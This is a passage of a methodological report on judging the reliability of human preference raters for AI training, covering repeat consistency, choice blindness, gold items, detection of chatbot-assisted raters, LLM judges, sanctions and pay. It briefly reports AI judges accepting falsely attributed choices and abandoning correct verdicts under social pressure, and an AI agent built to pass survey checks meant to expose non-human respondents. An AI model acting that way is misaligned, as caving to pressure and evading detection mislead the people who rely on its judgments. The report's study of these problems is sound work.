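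The researchers sorted the 44 cases by likely cause and attributed 25 to people having no real preference. Those 25 include all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the researchers put a case in this group when they could not think of a plausible reason to prefer one score to another. If someone found a greeting fine on Monday but too bland on Thursday, that case would also go in this group.

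A rater's scores can change while their preference stays the same. Suppose a rater gives two responses 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next. Both scores have moved by more than the threshold, but the rater still prefers the same response by the same margin. The rates from PRISM and PluriHarms therefore can't serve as a benchmark for repeated pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographic, political, psychological and behavioural traits predicted which PluriHarms raters were inconsistent, and found that these traits explained almost nothing. If that also holds for preference raters, an organisation can't use profiles to recruit consistent raters and will have to measure consistency directly.

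### Failing to notice a swapped choice

A different kind of experiment seems to show that people barely know their own preferences. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific and asked each to choose the better of two AI responses in 20 comparisons. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. In four comparisons per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

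People failed to object to 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps.

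The 91% doesn't measure inconsistency, because nobody in the experiment chose a second time. Wu lists repeated choices as a subject for future research. Noticing a swap requires remembering which text was which, and the justification page made this difficult by showing only one response, without its original label. A rater who firmly prefers one response might forget its wording and miss the swap, yet pick the same response again when shown both side by side. Raters can also remember the wording and spot the swap without having a real preference, in which case they might choose differently next week.

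The written justifications also suggest that people retained more of their original choice than the headline figure implies.

| Justification after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Gave only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

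More people defended their real choice than adopted the false one. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine of the 39 people who had never objected described the swaps. Some of them may have assumed the website had a fault, or preferred not to make a fuss. Language models classified the justifications. Wu reports checking the classifications by hand, but borderline cases could still change the figures in the middle rows.

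In ordinary preference work, the software saves the rater's choice before anyone asks for a reason, so choice blindness does not corrupt the label. Wu argues that silent awareness makes no difference to training data, because a rater who notices a swap and says nothing leaves the same corrupted label as one who doesn't notice. That would be true if the software swapped the responses before recording the choice.

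Choice blindness matters more when an organisation questions raters about old judgments. If it shows a rater one response and asks why they chose it, the rater may invent a reason. It should show both responses and ask the rater to choose again before explaining. It should also avoid asking about pairs it plans to repeat, because discussing a pair could change the result of the repeat. Wu cites an experiment with faces in which false feedback about a choice influenced people's later choices.

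### Consistent answers that are wrong

People who design tests distinguish reliability (getting the same result on repetition) from validity (measuring the right thing). Repeat consistency measures reliability. It also limits validity, because a rater who changes their mind must sometimes disagree with any fixed answer key. If a rater's consistency is C, their average agreement with any fixed set of answers on those pairs is at most 1/2 + √(2C − 1)/2. For a consistency of 68%, the limit is 80%.

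There is no such limit at the other end. A rater with perfect consistency could agree with the correct answers every time or never.

A stable bias can raise consistency. Someone who scores every PluriHarms prompt at 100, for instance, will never contradict themselves. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored prompts about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. It's impossible to tell from the consistency figures alone whether they were more alert to harm or whether some of them stayed near the top of the scale, where scores have less room to vary.

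A rater who uses a shortcut, such as always picking the longer response, gives equally stable answers. After Wu randomly swapped half of the training labels, which left no information about anyone's preferences, a small reward model still tended to rank longer responses higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Such a model gives the same text the same score every time, so it would be perfectly consistent despite having learned nothing about quality.

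Ordinary comparisons can reveal a shortcut that repeated pairs miss. Suppose raters pick the longer response 60% of the time on average, but one rater picks it 90% of the time. Over 300 comparisons, the standard error of that rater's share is less than 3 points, so chance can't explain the gap. The rater may like detail, so the organisation should look at pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse, such as a padded wrong answer. A rater who picks the longer response even in those pairs is probably judging by length.

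Consistency also can't reveal that a rater misreads the guidelines the same way every time, such as by counting mistakes instead of weighing their impact. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, and testing whether groups of people who otherwise judge alike respond differently to particular items. In preference work, a gold item that depends on the misread rule is a quicker check. If a rater has 98% consistency but misses every gold item that depends on the impact of errors, the organisation should explain the rule before suspecting carelessness.

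### How well a model can predict one rater

Inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict a rater's choices. Even a perfect model, which would always predict the response the rater favours, would be wrong whenever the rater picked the other.

The limit depends on how the rater's doubts are spread. If a rater with 68% consistency is equally unsure about every pair, the perfect model is right 80% of the time. If the rater has firm preferences on 36% of pairs and flips a coin on the rest, the model gets all of the 36% right and half of the remaining 64%, which makes 68%. These are the two extremes, so in general the highest possible accuracy lies between

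C and 1/2 + √(2C − 1)/2.

For a consistency of 90%, the range is from 90% to 95%. For 60%, it is from 60% to 72%.

Repeat consistency changes how to interpret a model's accuracy. In the memory study, participants repeated their "much better" choices only 73.9% of the time, so even a perfect model would correctly predict between 73.9% and 84.6% of them. The study's reward model correctly predicted 72.8%, for people whose choices it had not seen in training. That is between about two thirds and nearly all of the way from guessing to the best possible score.

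These figures are rough because they rest on 46 repeats. Across the confidence interval for consistency, the highest possible accuracy ranges from 60% to 91%, though the reward model's result makes the lowest values unlikely. The limit would also be higher than the formula suggests if some participants changed their answers to a tie. A language model asked to judge the pairs directly was right only 59.6% of the time. Participants' inconsistency does not explain this result, because the reward model did much better on the same pairs.

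A developer can raise the limit by testing a model only on pairs that the rater judged the same way twice. For the rater with p = 0.8 on every pair, the repeated choice is the favoured one in 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of these cases, so a perfect model could reach 94% instead of 80%. For the rater with firm preferences on 36% of pairs, the limit rises only from 68% to 76%, because many of the repeated choices match by chance. The test requires two labels for every pair and discards about a third of the pairs. It also leaves out many of the closest comparisons, so the result will overstate how well the model handles ordinary work.

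Inconsistent labels lower measured accuracy less when they are in the training data, where errors on different pairs can partly cancel out. When Wu swapped 30% of the training labels at random, the small reward model's accuracy on unaltered test labels fell by only 4.5 points. However, the model became much less certain, which a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss. The average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected responses halved once about 16% of the labels were swapped, and in a larger model it halved at about 33%.

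Wu found that swapping the 30% of labels on which the models were least certain did far more harm than swapping the 30% on which they were most certain. Raters are also most likely to change their minds on close pairs, but this result doesn't show how much harm their inconsistency does. Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which teaches the model the opposite of the original preferences, while a careful rater who is torn between two responses picks the less favoured one at most half the time.

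## Raters who use language models

A rater with near-perfect gold accuracy and very high repeat consistency may be unusually careful, or may be pasting every comparison into a chatbot. Gold items are poor at detecting chatbot use because they need clear answers, and a capable model usually gets clear questions right. They are worst at it when they were chosen based on a reward model's certainty, since that favours items that are easy for models. Repeated pairs are no better, because a model may be more consistent than a person.

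Suppose a rater judges 80% of comparisons carefully, gets 90% of clear gold items right and matches their earlier choice on 75% of repeated pairs. The rater then starts passing comparisons to a model that gets 98% of gold items right and gives the same answer on 95% of repeated pairs. The table's figures apply if the rater delegates the same pairs both times they appear.

| Share passed to the model | Gold accuracy | Commitment rate from the formula | Repeat consistency | Labels from the rater's own careful judgment |
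|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.80 | 75% | 80% |
| Half | 94% | 0.88 | 85% | 40% |
| All | 98% | 0.96 | 95% | 0% |

As raters rely more on a language model, their scores on every check rise, but their labels record less of what they prefer. This matters most when people disagree about a pair. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer the first response, the language model always picks it, and a fifth of raters let the model choose for them. The first response then gets 76% of the choices, and a reward model trained on those labels would score it about 1.15 points above the second response instead of 0.85.

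### What models can pass and how often people use them

Conventional checks do little to stop a language model that answers without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent, built by Westwood, that passed 99.8% of quality checks over 6,000 trials. The checks included instruction-following tasks, logic puzzles and questions designed to expose non-human respondents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood overstated the danger and conflated distinct risks. Two of them have worked for or advised the recruitment platform Prolific.

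The best evidence on how often people use models comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). They matched the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The published figures imply that even those 21 used it on only about 5 or 6% of their own submissions, so this use might barely change a rater's overall scores.

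Some details are less reassuring for preference work. About 55% of the assisted submissions involved subjective answers, such as preferences or evaluations, and 53% involved fixed formats, such as choices or ratings. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions. Assistance was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. The 1% figure may be too low, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services whose histories the study did not collect. It may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the study used ChatGPT at least weekly.

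Rates of suspected AI use differ greatly between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2025 and looked for copying, pasting and admissions of AI use. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. The Prolific figure is only 4 people out of 50, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

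Estimates conflict on how many survey respondents are AI agents working with no human involvement. Sehgal and colleagues cite *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that such agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of that study's authors work for Prolific. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6% to 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they used. People tested in person failed 2.4% of the time, so false alarms could explain about two fifths of the failures on the platform with the lowest rate.

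None of these studies follows preference raters on long contracts with labelling vendors. These raters have more to lose if they are caught using a language model, but they also read long texts all day, which may tempt them to use one. It is hard to say which matters more.

Some people who use models still fail easy checks. Current chatbots all answered Xu and Malkin's comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of suspected model users did, compared with 91% of other participants. The researchers think these users had a model write their open-ended answers but carelessly answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Gold items would catch such raters. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, compared with 8 of the other 153 participants, so the gap in correct answers may largely reflect the platform.

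### Checking facts and handing over the choice

Using a model isn't always misconduct. Liu, Zeng and colleagues let Skywork's annotators consult search engines and frontier models, as long as the annotators took responsibility for the final judgment, and still call the result human annotation. The help was probably useful, since people working without language models missed about a fifth of the verified answers.

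In the Euro 2024 comparison, a rater who asks a model who won the final is checking a fact, while one who asks which response is better is letting the model make the choice. Asking for a list of the faults in both responses falls somewhere between, because the model's output then determines what counts as a fault and which faults are mentioned. The Skywork project had a version of this problem. A language model drafted criteria for judging each pair, and these drafts could have influenced the annotators' choices even though the annotators edited and verified them.

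Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, similarly distinguishes consultation that changes only how people express an answer from consultation that shapes how they reach it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed researchers about written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 120 who commented on acceptable AI use, 51% described situations in which some help might be fine, and 12% said it never was.

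A workable rule for preference raters is that they may look up individual claims but may not show a model both responses or ask it which is better. The guidelines should give examples of each, and the rating screen should have a box where raters report what they looked up. Gold items can't show whether raters follow this rule, because a rater who only looks up a date and one who pastes the whole comparison into a model will both get the item right.

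### When the rater is openly a model

Developers also use language models openly as judges, which lets researchers compare a model's consistency with its agreement with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Nine people scored the same responses.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people's average score | Average error |
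|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points |

The more consistent model agreed less with people. The people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among them can't explain the result. But the models were small, the responses came from the very old GPT-2, and the judges gave numerical scores instead of choosing between responses. A model's settings can also make it more consistent, because with randomness turned off it will usually give the same output each time.

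Stronger models do much better. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 to compare research proposals, showing each pair in both orders to reduce position bias. On ten topics that two researchers also judged, a model and a researcher preferred opposite proposals in 7% to 10% of comparisons, and the two researchers did so in 10%. Exact agreement, counting ties, was about 64% between models and researchers and 44% between the two researchers. These figures do not measure how often a model changed its verdict when the order changed, which an organisation would need to check for its own judge.

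Repeated pairs for a model judge should start in a new conversation, because otherwise the model can read its earlier answer. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When their first answer had been a choice without reasoning, several accepted the mistake more often, and one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Social pressure had a larger effect in a separate test, where Wu reported the choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. The typical model gave way 91% of the time.

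### Pairs on which people and models differ

An organisation can check whether raters use models by including items that people and models answer differently. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video check that only 17% of AI-agent runs passed. Passing such a check is strong evidence that a rater is not an agent working alone, but it does not show whether a person is consulting a chatbot about other items.

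Open questions can also separate suspected model users from other participants. When Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, compared with 1 of the other 153 participants. If used to screen individuals, this question would miss about two thirds of the suspected users, and it would stop working if models began to answer it differently. The high pass rate of Westwood's agent suggests that questions written to expose a model can lose their value quickly.

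For preferences, the organisation could run several current models on ordinary comparisons and keep those on which careful people usually disagree with the models. Suppose it finds 20 pairs on which people side with the models 20% of the time, and investigates any rater who sides with them on ten or more. A typical honest rater would reach ten about 0.3% of the time, while a rater who copied a model that gave the expected answer 90% of the time would almost always reach it. But an honest rater who likes the polished answers that models favour, and sides with the models 60% of the time, would reach ten 87% of the time. The test would therefore penalise some honest raters for their taste, as a badly chosen gold item does.

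### Unusual similarity between raters

Raters who copy the same model will agree with one another, so ordinary agreement scores can reward them. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) examined a preference dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. Before any correction, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other.

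One method counts only the agreement that a model's answers cannot explain. The organisation has a model label the comparisons, then groups those with the same label. Within each group, it checks whether a rater's answers match colleagues' answers to the same comparison more often than they match colleagues' answers to other comparisons. Raters who use their own judgment should score above zero, because they should notice differences between comparisons that the model's labels don't reflect, while raters who only copy the model should score near zero.

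To test the method, the researchers replaced some raters' labels with GPT-4's answers, random answers, or answers that mostly repeated the most common one. They measured the chance that a real rater would score higher than a simulated cheat, which would be 50% by guessing. Their method averaged 85% on the preference data, and four older methods averaged 65% to 70%. In the worst tenth of trials, the older methods fell to 45% or below, so they ranked cheats above real raters more than half the time.

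These results depend on simulated cheats who used a model that is now old. The method works best when the organisation correctly guesses which model the raters are using, and it needs several raters per comparison, which many projects do not pay for. It is also unreliable against raters who form their own opinion and then blend it with the model's.

Even at 85%, the method is too weak to justify accusing anyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 raters copy a model, and both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. A cut-off that flags 10% of honest raters would catch about 57% of the copyists. It would flag 95 honest raters and 29 copyists, so about three quarters of the flagged raters would be honest.

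### Written reasons and supervised sessions

Asking for reasons gives an organisation more to examine, but a model can write reasons too. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected model users wrote longer answers to one open question, with a median of 31 words against 12, and their answers were more alike. Two people who read the responses identified most of the suspects, but they did not suspect 11 people who had been flagged based on copying, pasting and self-reports, and they suspected 6 who had not been flagged.

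Polished writing doesn't show that a model made the choice, because a rater may decide alone and then ask a chatbot to correct the grammar. Of the researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about this practice, 18% considered it acceptable. Clumsy writing doesn't prove that a rater is a bot, either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries with little English. This matters for HelpSteer3, whose workforce is international.

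Interviewing raters about old choices is also risky. Wu found that when people defended a choice they had not made, their reasons were as long as those they gave for their real choices and took as long to write. A fluent account therefore does not show that the choice was the rater's own, and an honest rater may give an unconvincing account of a real choice.

Researchers often treat unusually fast work as a sign of model use, but there is little evidence for this. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen model use in their data did so. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using models took longer than the others, with a median of about 10 minutes against 6, although the difference could be due to chance. Copying and pasting is more informative when someone repeatedly copies the task and pastes in outside text, but 31% of participants copied or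 pasted something at least once. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, saw copying or pasting in up to 45% of their participants, which is at best an upper limit on model use.

Attempts to stop raters from using language models have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they suspected none of using it, compared with 4 of 50 who weren't asked. Chance could explain this difference. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste reduced suspected use, but 29% of the responses were then irrelevant or nearly empty.

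Supervised sessions, in an office or on a monitored screen, offer the most control. They may also cost less than they appear to. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93. Students recruited locally cost $69 for the same number, though crowdworkers cost less per correct answer. For larger groups, *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting widely for a first study and inviting back only those who provide good data.

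A supervised session can also test a rater whose earlier labels look suspicious. The organisation could have the rater judge 60 old comparisons again without a model, then check whether the earlier labels match the rater's new choices or a model's answers more closely. Careful people also change their minds, so the organisation would need to compare the result with those of trusted raters who take the same test. If trusted raters match their earlier choices 68% of the time, the standard error for one person on 60 pairs is about 6 points. A rater who matches on 60% could easily be honest. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a 45% match, though nerves or a long gap between the two sessions might account for it.

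## Acting on a rater's scores

A rater's gold accuracy and repeat consistency are more informative together than separately. Carelessness usually lowers both, while consistently misreading the guidelines lowers only gold accuracy. But every combination of scores has several possible causes, so an organisation should decide what to check next before deciding on a sanction.

### Four combinations of scores

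"High" and "low" should be relative to trusted raters' scores on a similar mix of items. A score is low if its whole confidence interval lies below the trusted raters' average. If the interval is too wide to tell, the rater needs more test items before anyone uses the table.

| Gold accuracy | Repeat consistency | Likely causes | Next check | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Careful work, or answers copied from a language model | Blind audit of ordinary comparisons | Normal testing, unless the audit disagrees |
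| High | Low | Honest doubt about close pairs, or extra care on recognised gold items | Consistency on pairs with an obvious winner, and time spent on gold items | Extra labels on close pairs if the doubt is honest |
| Low | High | A misread rule, wrong keys, unusual taste or a shortcut | Misses sorted by rule, and a fresh look at the keys | Explain the rule or correct the key |
| Low | Low | Guessing, tiredness, lack of skill or too little time | More gold items, recent scores against older ones, and working conditions | Retrain or reduce new work, and remove the rater if nothing improves |

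Raters with high gold accuracy and low consistency are easy to treat unfairly. Gold items have clear answers and most of the queue doesn't, so a careful rater can get the gold items right and still answer differently when other pairs are repeated. Low scores on both measures are the best evidence of poor work, but the organisation may have caused them by setting a time limit too short for reading both responses.

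### One rater from raw counts to a decision

Suppose a rater has judged 300 comparisons a week for eight weeks. Gold items made up 5% of the queue throughout, and repeats made up another 5% from the third week, because of the two-week delay. That gives 120 gold items and 90 repeated pairs, but 8 of the pairs drop out because the rater called a tie. Trusted raters average 92% on the gold items and 84% on the repeats.

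| Check | Count | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gold items | 96 of 120 | 80.0% | 72.0% to 86.2% |
| All repeats without a tie | 72 of 82 | 87.8% | 79.0% to 93.2% |
| Repeats with the order kept | 37 of 41 | 90.2% | 77.5% to 96.1% |
| Repeats with the order reversed | 35 of 41 | 85.4% | 71.6% to 93.1% |

The gold score is clearly low. The coin-flip formula converts it to a commitment rate of 0.6, and a manager who relied on that figure alone might dismiss the rater for ignoring 40% of the work.

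The repeats make that explanation unlikely. Someone who guessed on 40% of comparisons would match on 80% of repeats at best, and on 68% if they guessed independently each time. Even at 80%, they would match on at least 72 of 82 repeats only about one time in twenty. The gap between the two orders is smaller than its standard error of 7 points, so there is no sign of position bias either.

The next step is to sort the 24 missed gold items by the rule that determines the correct answer. Fifteen of them involve an explicit length limit.

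| Gold items | Count | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided by a length limit | 3 of 18 | 16.7% | 5.8% to 39.2% |
| All others | 93 of 102 | 91.2% | 84.1% to 95.3% |

A score of 3 out of 18 is too low for guessing. A rater who guessed would score that low only 0.4% of the time on a single rule, and at most 4% of the time on at least one of ten rules. The rater is evidently applying the wrong rule. Trusted raters get these items right 93% of the time, so the answer keys are probably sound. A supervisor gives the rater a new pair of the same kind and asks for a choice and a reason. The rater explains that they treat length limits as rough guidance.

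The organisation therefore explains the rule to the rater, using two examples, and imposes no penalty. Over the next four weeks it plants 20 new length-limit items, and the rater must answer at least 16 correctly to pass. A rater who is now 90% accurate on these items has a 96% chance of passing, while one who still follows the old rule has almost none.

The rater's 2,190 old labels, not counting gold items and second showings, also need attention. If 15% depend on a length limit, as in the gold set, about 330 are doubtful. Relabelling those at $0.70 each, the top of Skywork's range, would cost about $230, while relabelling all of them would cost over $1,500.

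### What each response costs when the score is wrong

Some responses do little harm if the rater turns out to have been careful all along, and others cost that person a job.

| Response | Cost to a careful rater | Cost to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A few minutes, and perhaps a nudge towards the requester's taste | A supervisor's time |
| Retraining | Hours of work, possibly unpaid | Trainers' time and delayed labels |
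| More testing | Very little if test items are paid | Fewer new labels, and faster use of gold items |
| Down-weighting | No lost pay, but less influence and no chance to object | Part of the value of good labels |
| Withheld bonus | Lost income | Distrust, and good raters leaving |
| Removal | The job, and sometimes pay already earned | Recruitment, relabelling and a narrower range of views |

More testing is usually the best first response to a doubtful score. Raising a rater's share of gold items from 5% to 20% for two weeks yields 120 gold answers and replaces 90 ordinary labels, worth about $63 at the same price. Suspension costs the rater much more. In 2025, AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers. They reported medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, which together give $435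 a week. At the 1.1% weekly failure rate calculated earlier for a rater with 90% accuracy, a week's unpaid suspension after each failure would cost that rater an average of about $250 a year through chance alone.

Several annotation projects first respond to errors with feedback or retraining. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset of AI safety labels, project leads rechecked at least 15% of the work and sent annotators corrections with short explanations. Between batches, annotators had at least one full working day to correct their own labels, without looking at anyone else's. This approach suits preference work if raters correct only rule violations. If they also change judgments of taste after seeing a supervisor's corrections, the labels will reflect the supervisor's preferences. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025), on labelling personal information, describes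 retraining on common error patterns and live question sessions.

Sanctions can also increase in steps. For *EmoBench-UA* (2025), a set of Ukrainian texts labelled for emotion, annotators were temporarily banned and had to repeat the training if their accuracy on hidden control tasks fell below 40% over their last ten pages. Those who submitted three pages in a row in under 15 seconds each were banned permanently. Punishing speed more severely than low accuracy is sensible for short texts, since extreme speed is hard to excuse and a low score may have an innocent cause.

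Other projects remove people on much less evidence. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports on eight annotators who took a qualification test for labelling German comments about immigrants. The team excluded one annotator who passed two of three attention checks (67%) because the threshold was 80%. With only three checks, meeting that threshold requires a perfect score, and the 95% confidence interval for two out of three runs from 21% to 94%. The team excluded a second annotator, who had passed the checks, for rarely agreeing with the others about whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. That person may have misunderstood the question or had a different view of what counts as negative.

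Leniency also has drawbacks. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reports that several prolific Amazon Mechanical Turk workers hired to label Reddit posts were not reading the text, though they had passed the platform's usual filters, including an approval rating of at least 98%. According to the paper, many requesters avoid rejecting bad work because they fear hostile reviews. The researchers removed workers who matched the majority of their colleagues less than 25% of the time and had others relabel those posts. A worker choosing evenly among the three labels would match about a third of the time, so this cut-off caught only the worst cases and put few honest dissenters at risk.

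Down-weighting keeps a rater's labels but reduces their influence. At half weight, two of them count as one in training. But raters never see the weights, so they can't contest them, and a mistaken weight can last as long as the dataset.

### A bonus for passing or pay for each point

The two 2025 papers on monitoring preference raters also examine how pay should depend on test results. Both analyse threshold pay, in which a rater gets a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare this with proportional pay, which rises by the same amount for each test item passed.

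When raters get a bonus for reaching a set score, such as $100 for 90% on clear gold items, they tend to settle just above that score.

| Commitment rate | Expected gold accuracy | Chance of the bonus with 100 items | Chance of the bonus with 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.90 | 95.0% | 98.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.85 | 92.5% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.80 | 90.0% | 58% | 54% |

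Suppose each five-point rise in the commitment rate takes effort that the rater values at $5. With 100 items, the rater will relax from 0.95 to 0.90, which saves $5 in effort and costs about $1 in expected bonus. Relaxing further to 0.85 would cost another $12, so the rater stops at 0.90. With 400 items, that second step costs only about $3, so the rater stops at 0.85. More testing makes the rater less careful here because a more precise test leaves less need for a safety margin. Liu, Cai and colleagues call this "shrinking" the effort level. A company that adds items must adjust the pass mark or the payments to keep the same level of care.

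Under proportional pay, a rater whose commitment rate falls loses pay on average, even if their accuracy stays above what would have been a pass mark. If each percentage point of gold accuracy earns $4, every five-point fall in the commitment rate costs the rater $10 on average, regardless of their starting rate or the number of items.

Liu, Wang and colleagues measure each scheme against an ideal in which the company can see how careful a rater is and pay for exactly that. Real schemes fall short mainly because test scores involve luck, and people who dislike risk want extra pay for accepting it. With n test items, the company's shortfall shrinks in proportion to

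1/√(I n log n) for threshold pay

1/(I n) for proportional pay.

No scheme can reduce the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay. Going from 100 items to 400 divides the shortfall by about 2.3 under threshold pay and by 4 under proportional pay. To cut the shortfall to a tenth of its level at 100 items, a company would need about 5,400 items with threshold pay and 1,000 with proportional pay. These rates show how fast each scheme improves as items are added, but not which is better at a particular number of items.

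The Fisher information I measures how well one test item distinguishes slightly different levels of care. For repeated pairs it equals c²/(1 − c²η²), where c = 1 − δ and δ is the instability of careful judgments. At η = 0.9, raising δ from 0 to 0.2 cuts I from 5.3 to 1.3, so proportional pay needs about four times as many repeated pairs to get equally close to the ideal.

The results depend on several assumptions:

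- Raters dislike risk, know the payment rule and can adjust their care by any amount.
- Extra care becomes no easier as the rater becomes more careful.
- The company gains from better labels, but by no more with each further improvement.
- Pay stays within fixed limits, and test items are independent.

Changing these assumptions can reverse the ranking. If raters could choose only from a few separate levels of effort, threshold pay would approach the best result possible with those levels exponentially fast. Proportional pay could reach the ideal with a single test item if raters cared only about their average earnings, but people living on $435 a week probably also care about how much their earnings vary.

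Neither paper reports a trial that paid real raters under both schemes. Both schemes also reward a high score regardless of how the rater got it. A rater could earn consistency pay by always picking the longer response, or gold-accuracy pay by asking a chatbot. Modest proportional pay on top of a secure base wage is probably safer, because a single unlucky item then costs the rater little.

### How filtering changes the recorded views

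Removing inconsistent raters can change what a dataset appears to show about people's opinions. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated content 13.2 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts.

A simulation in an appendix repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a score of 50 or more as harmful. Compared with the labels from all raters, 17 prompts changed label when the five came from the consistent half, and 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. The appendix gives no percentages. If the 18.6% combines both counts, the total would be about 150 prompts, and keeping only the consistent raters would have flipped about 11%. Some of these changes may also be due to chance, since five raters can easily give a different majority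 from the full group on a close prompt.

Whether filtering made the labels better or worse depends partly on the inconsistency score, which measured how much a person's ratings varied among different prompts on the same theme, relative to that person's usual variation. Someone who rates every prompt about weapons at 95 counts as very consistent, while someone who rates a vague question differently from detailed instructions may count as inconsistent, even though that could be the more careful judgment. Filtering on this score could therefore remove people who make fine distinctions and keep those who object to a whole subject.

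Personal traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. After the model accounted for them, differences between raters made up about 11% of the remaining variation and differences between themes about half. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from the subject matter, and removing raters won't fix that. Because traits predict so little, filtering could also move a dataset's average opinion by several points without changing its balance of age, sex and politics, and a company that checks only demographics would miss the change.

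Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by inconsistency improves a reward model. They recommend reviewing flagged raters individually before excluding anyone. Their suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is too low for deciding whom to exclude, because a rater who matches on 14 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency anywhere from 48% to 85%. Before removing a group of raters from a preference dataset, an organisation should compare the majority choice on each pair with and without them. If many choices change, it should read those pairs and decide whether the group made mistakes or had different preferences.

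### Raters' accounts of tests and suspensions

Raters often don't know how their employers judge them. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, only 14% of respondents thought the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear. Thirty-one per cent had been suspended, and 88% of those weren't paid during the suspension. These figures cover suspensions for any reason, not just failed tests. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints.

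In the interviews, one rater for the contractor Telus said that the company scored raters weekly on quality-control tasks but trained them only for simple work. A worker for GlobalLogic, which rates AI responses for Google, said raters had to be 97% accurate and received almost no training. If GlobalLogic measured accuracy on 20 items, a rater whose true accuracy was exactly 97% would miss the requirement 46% of the time.

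A former worker for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for AI-training work, said that the company treated subjective projects as objective. The worker was a business expert whose work had been marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. Managers told workers to raise their average by doing more good tasks, and didn't examine the appeal properly. Another former Outlier worker lost access for three months, received what looked like a template reply from support, and regained access only after a manager intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged them for no good reason, though the interview isn't enough to confirm that.

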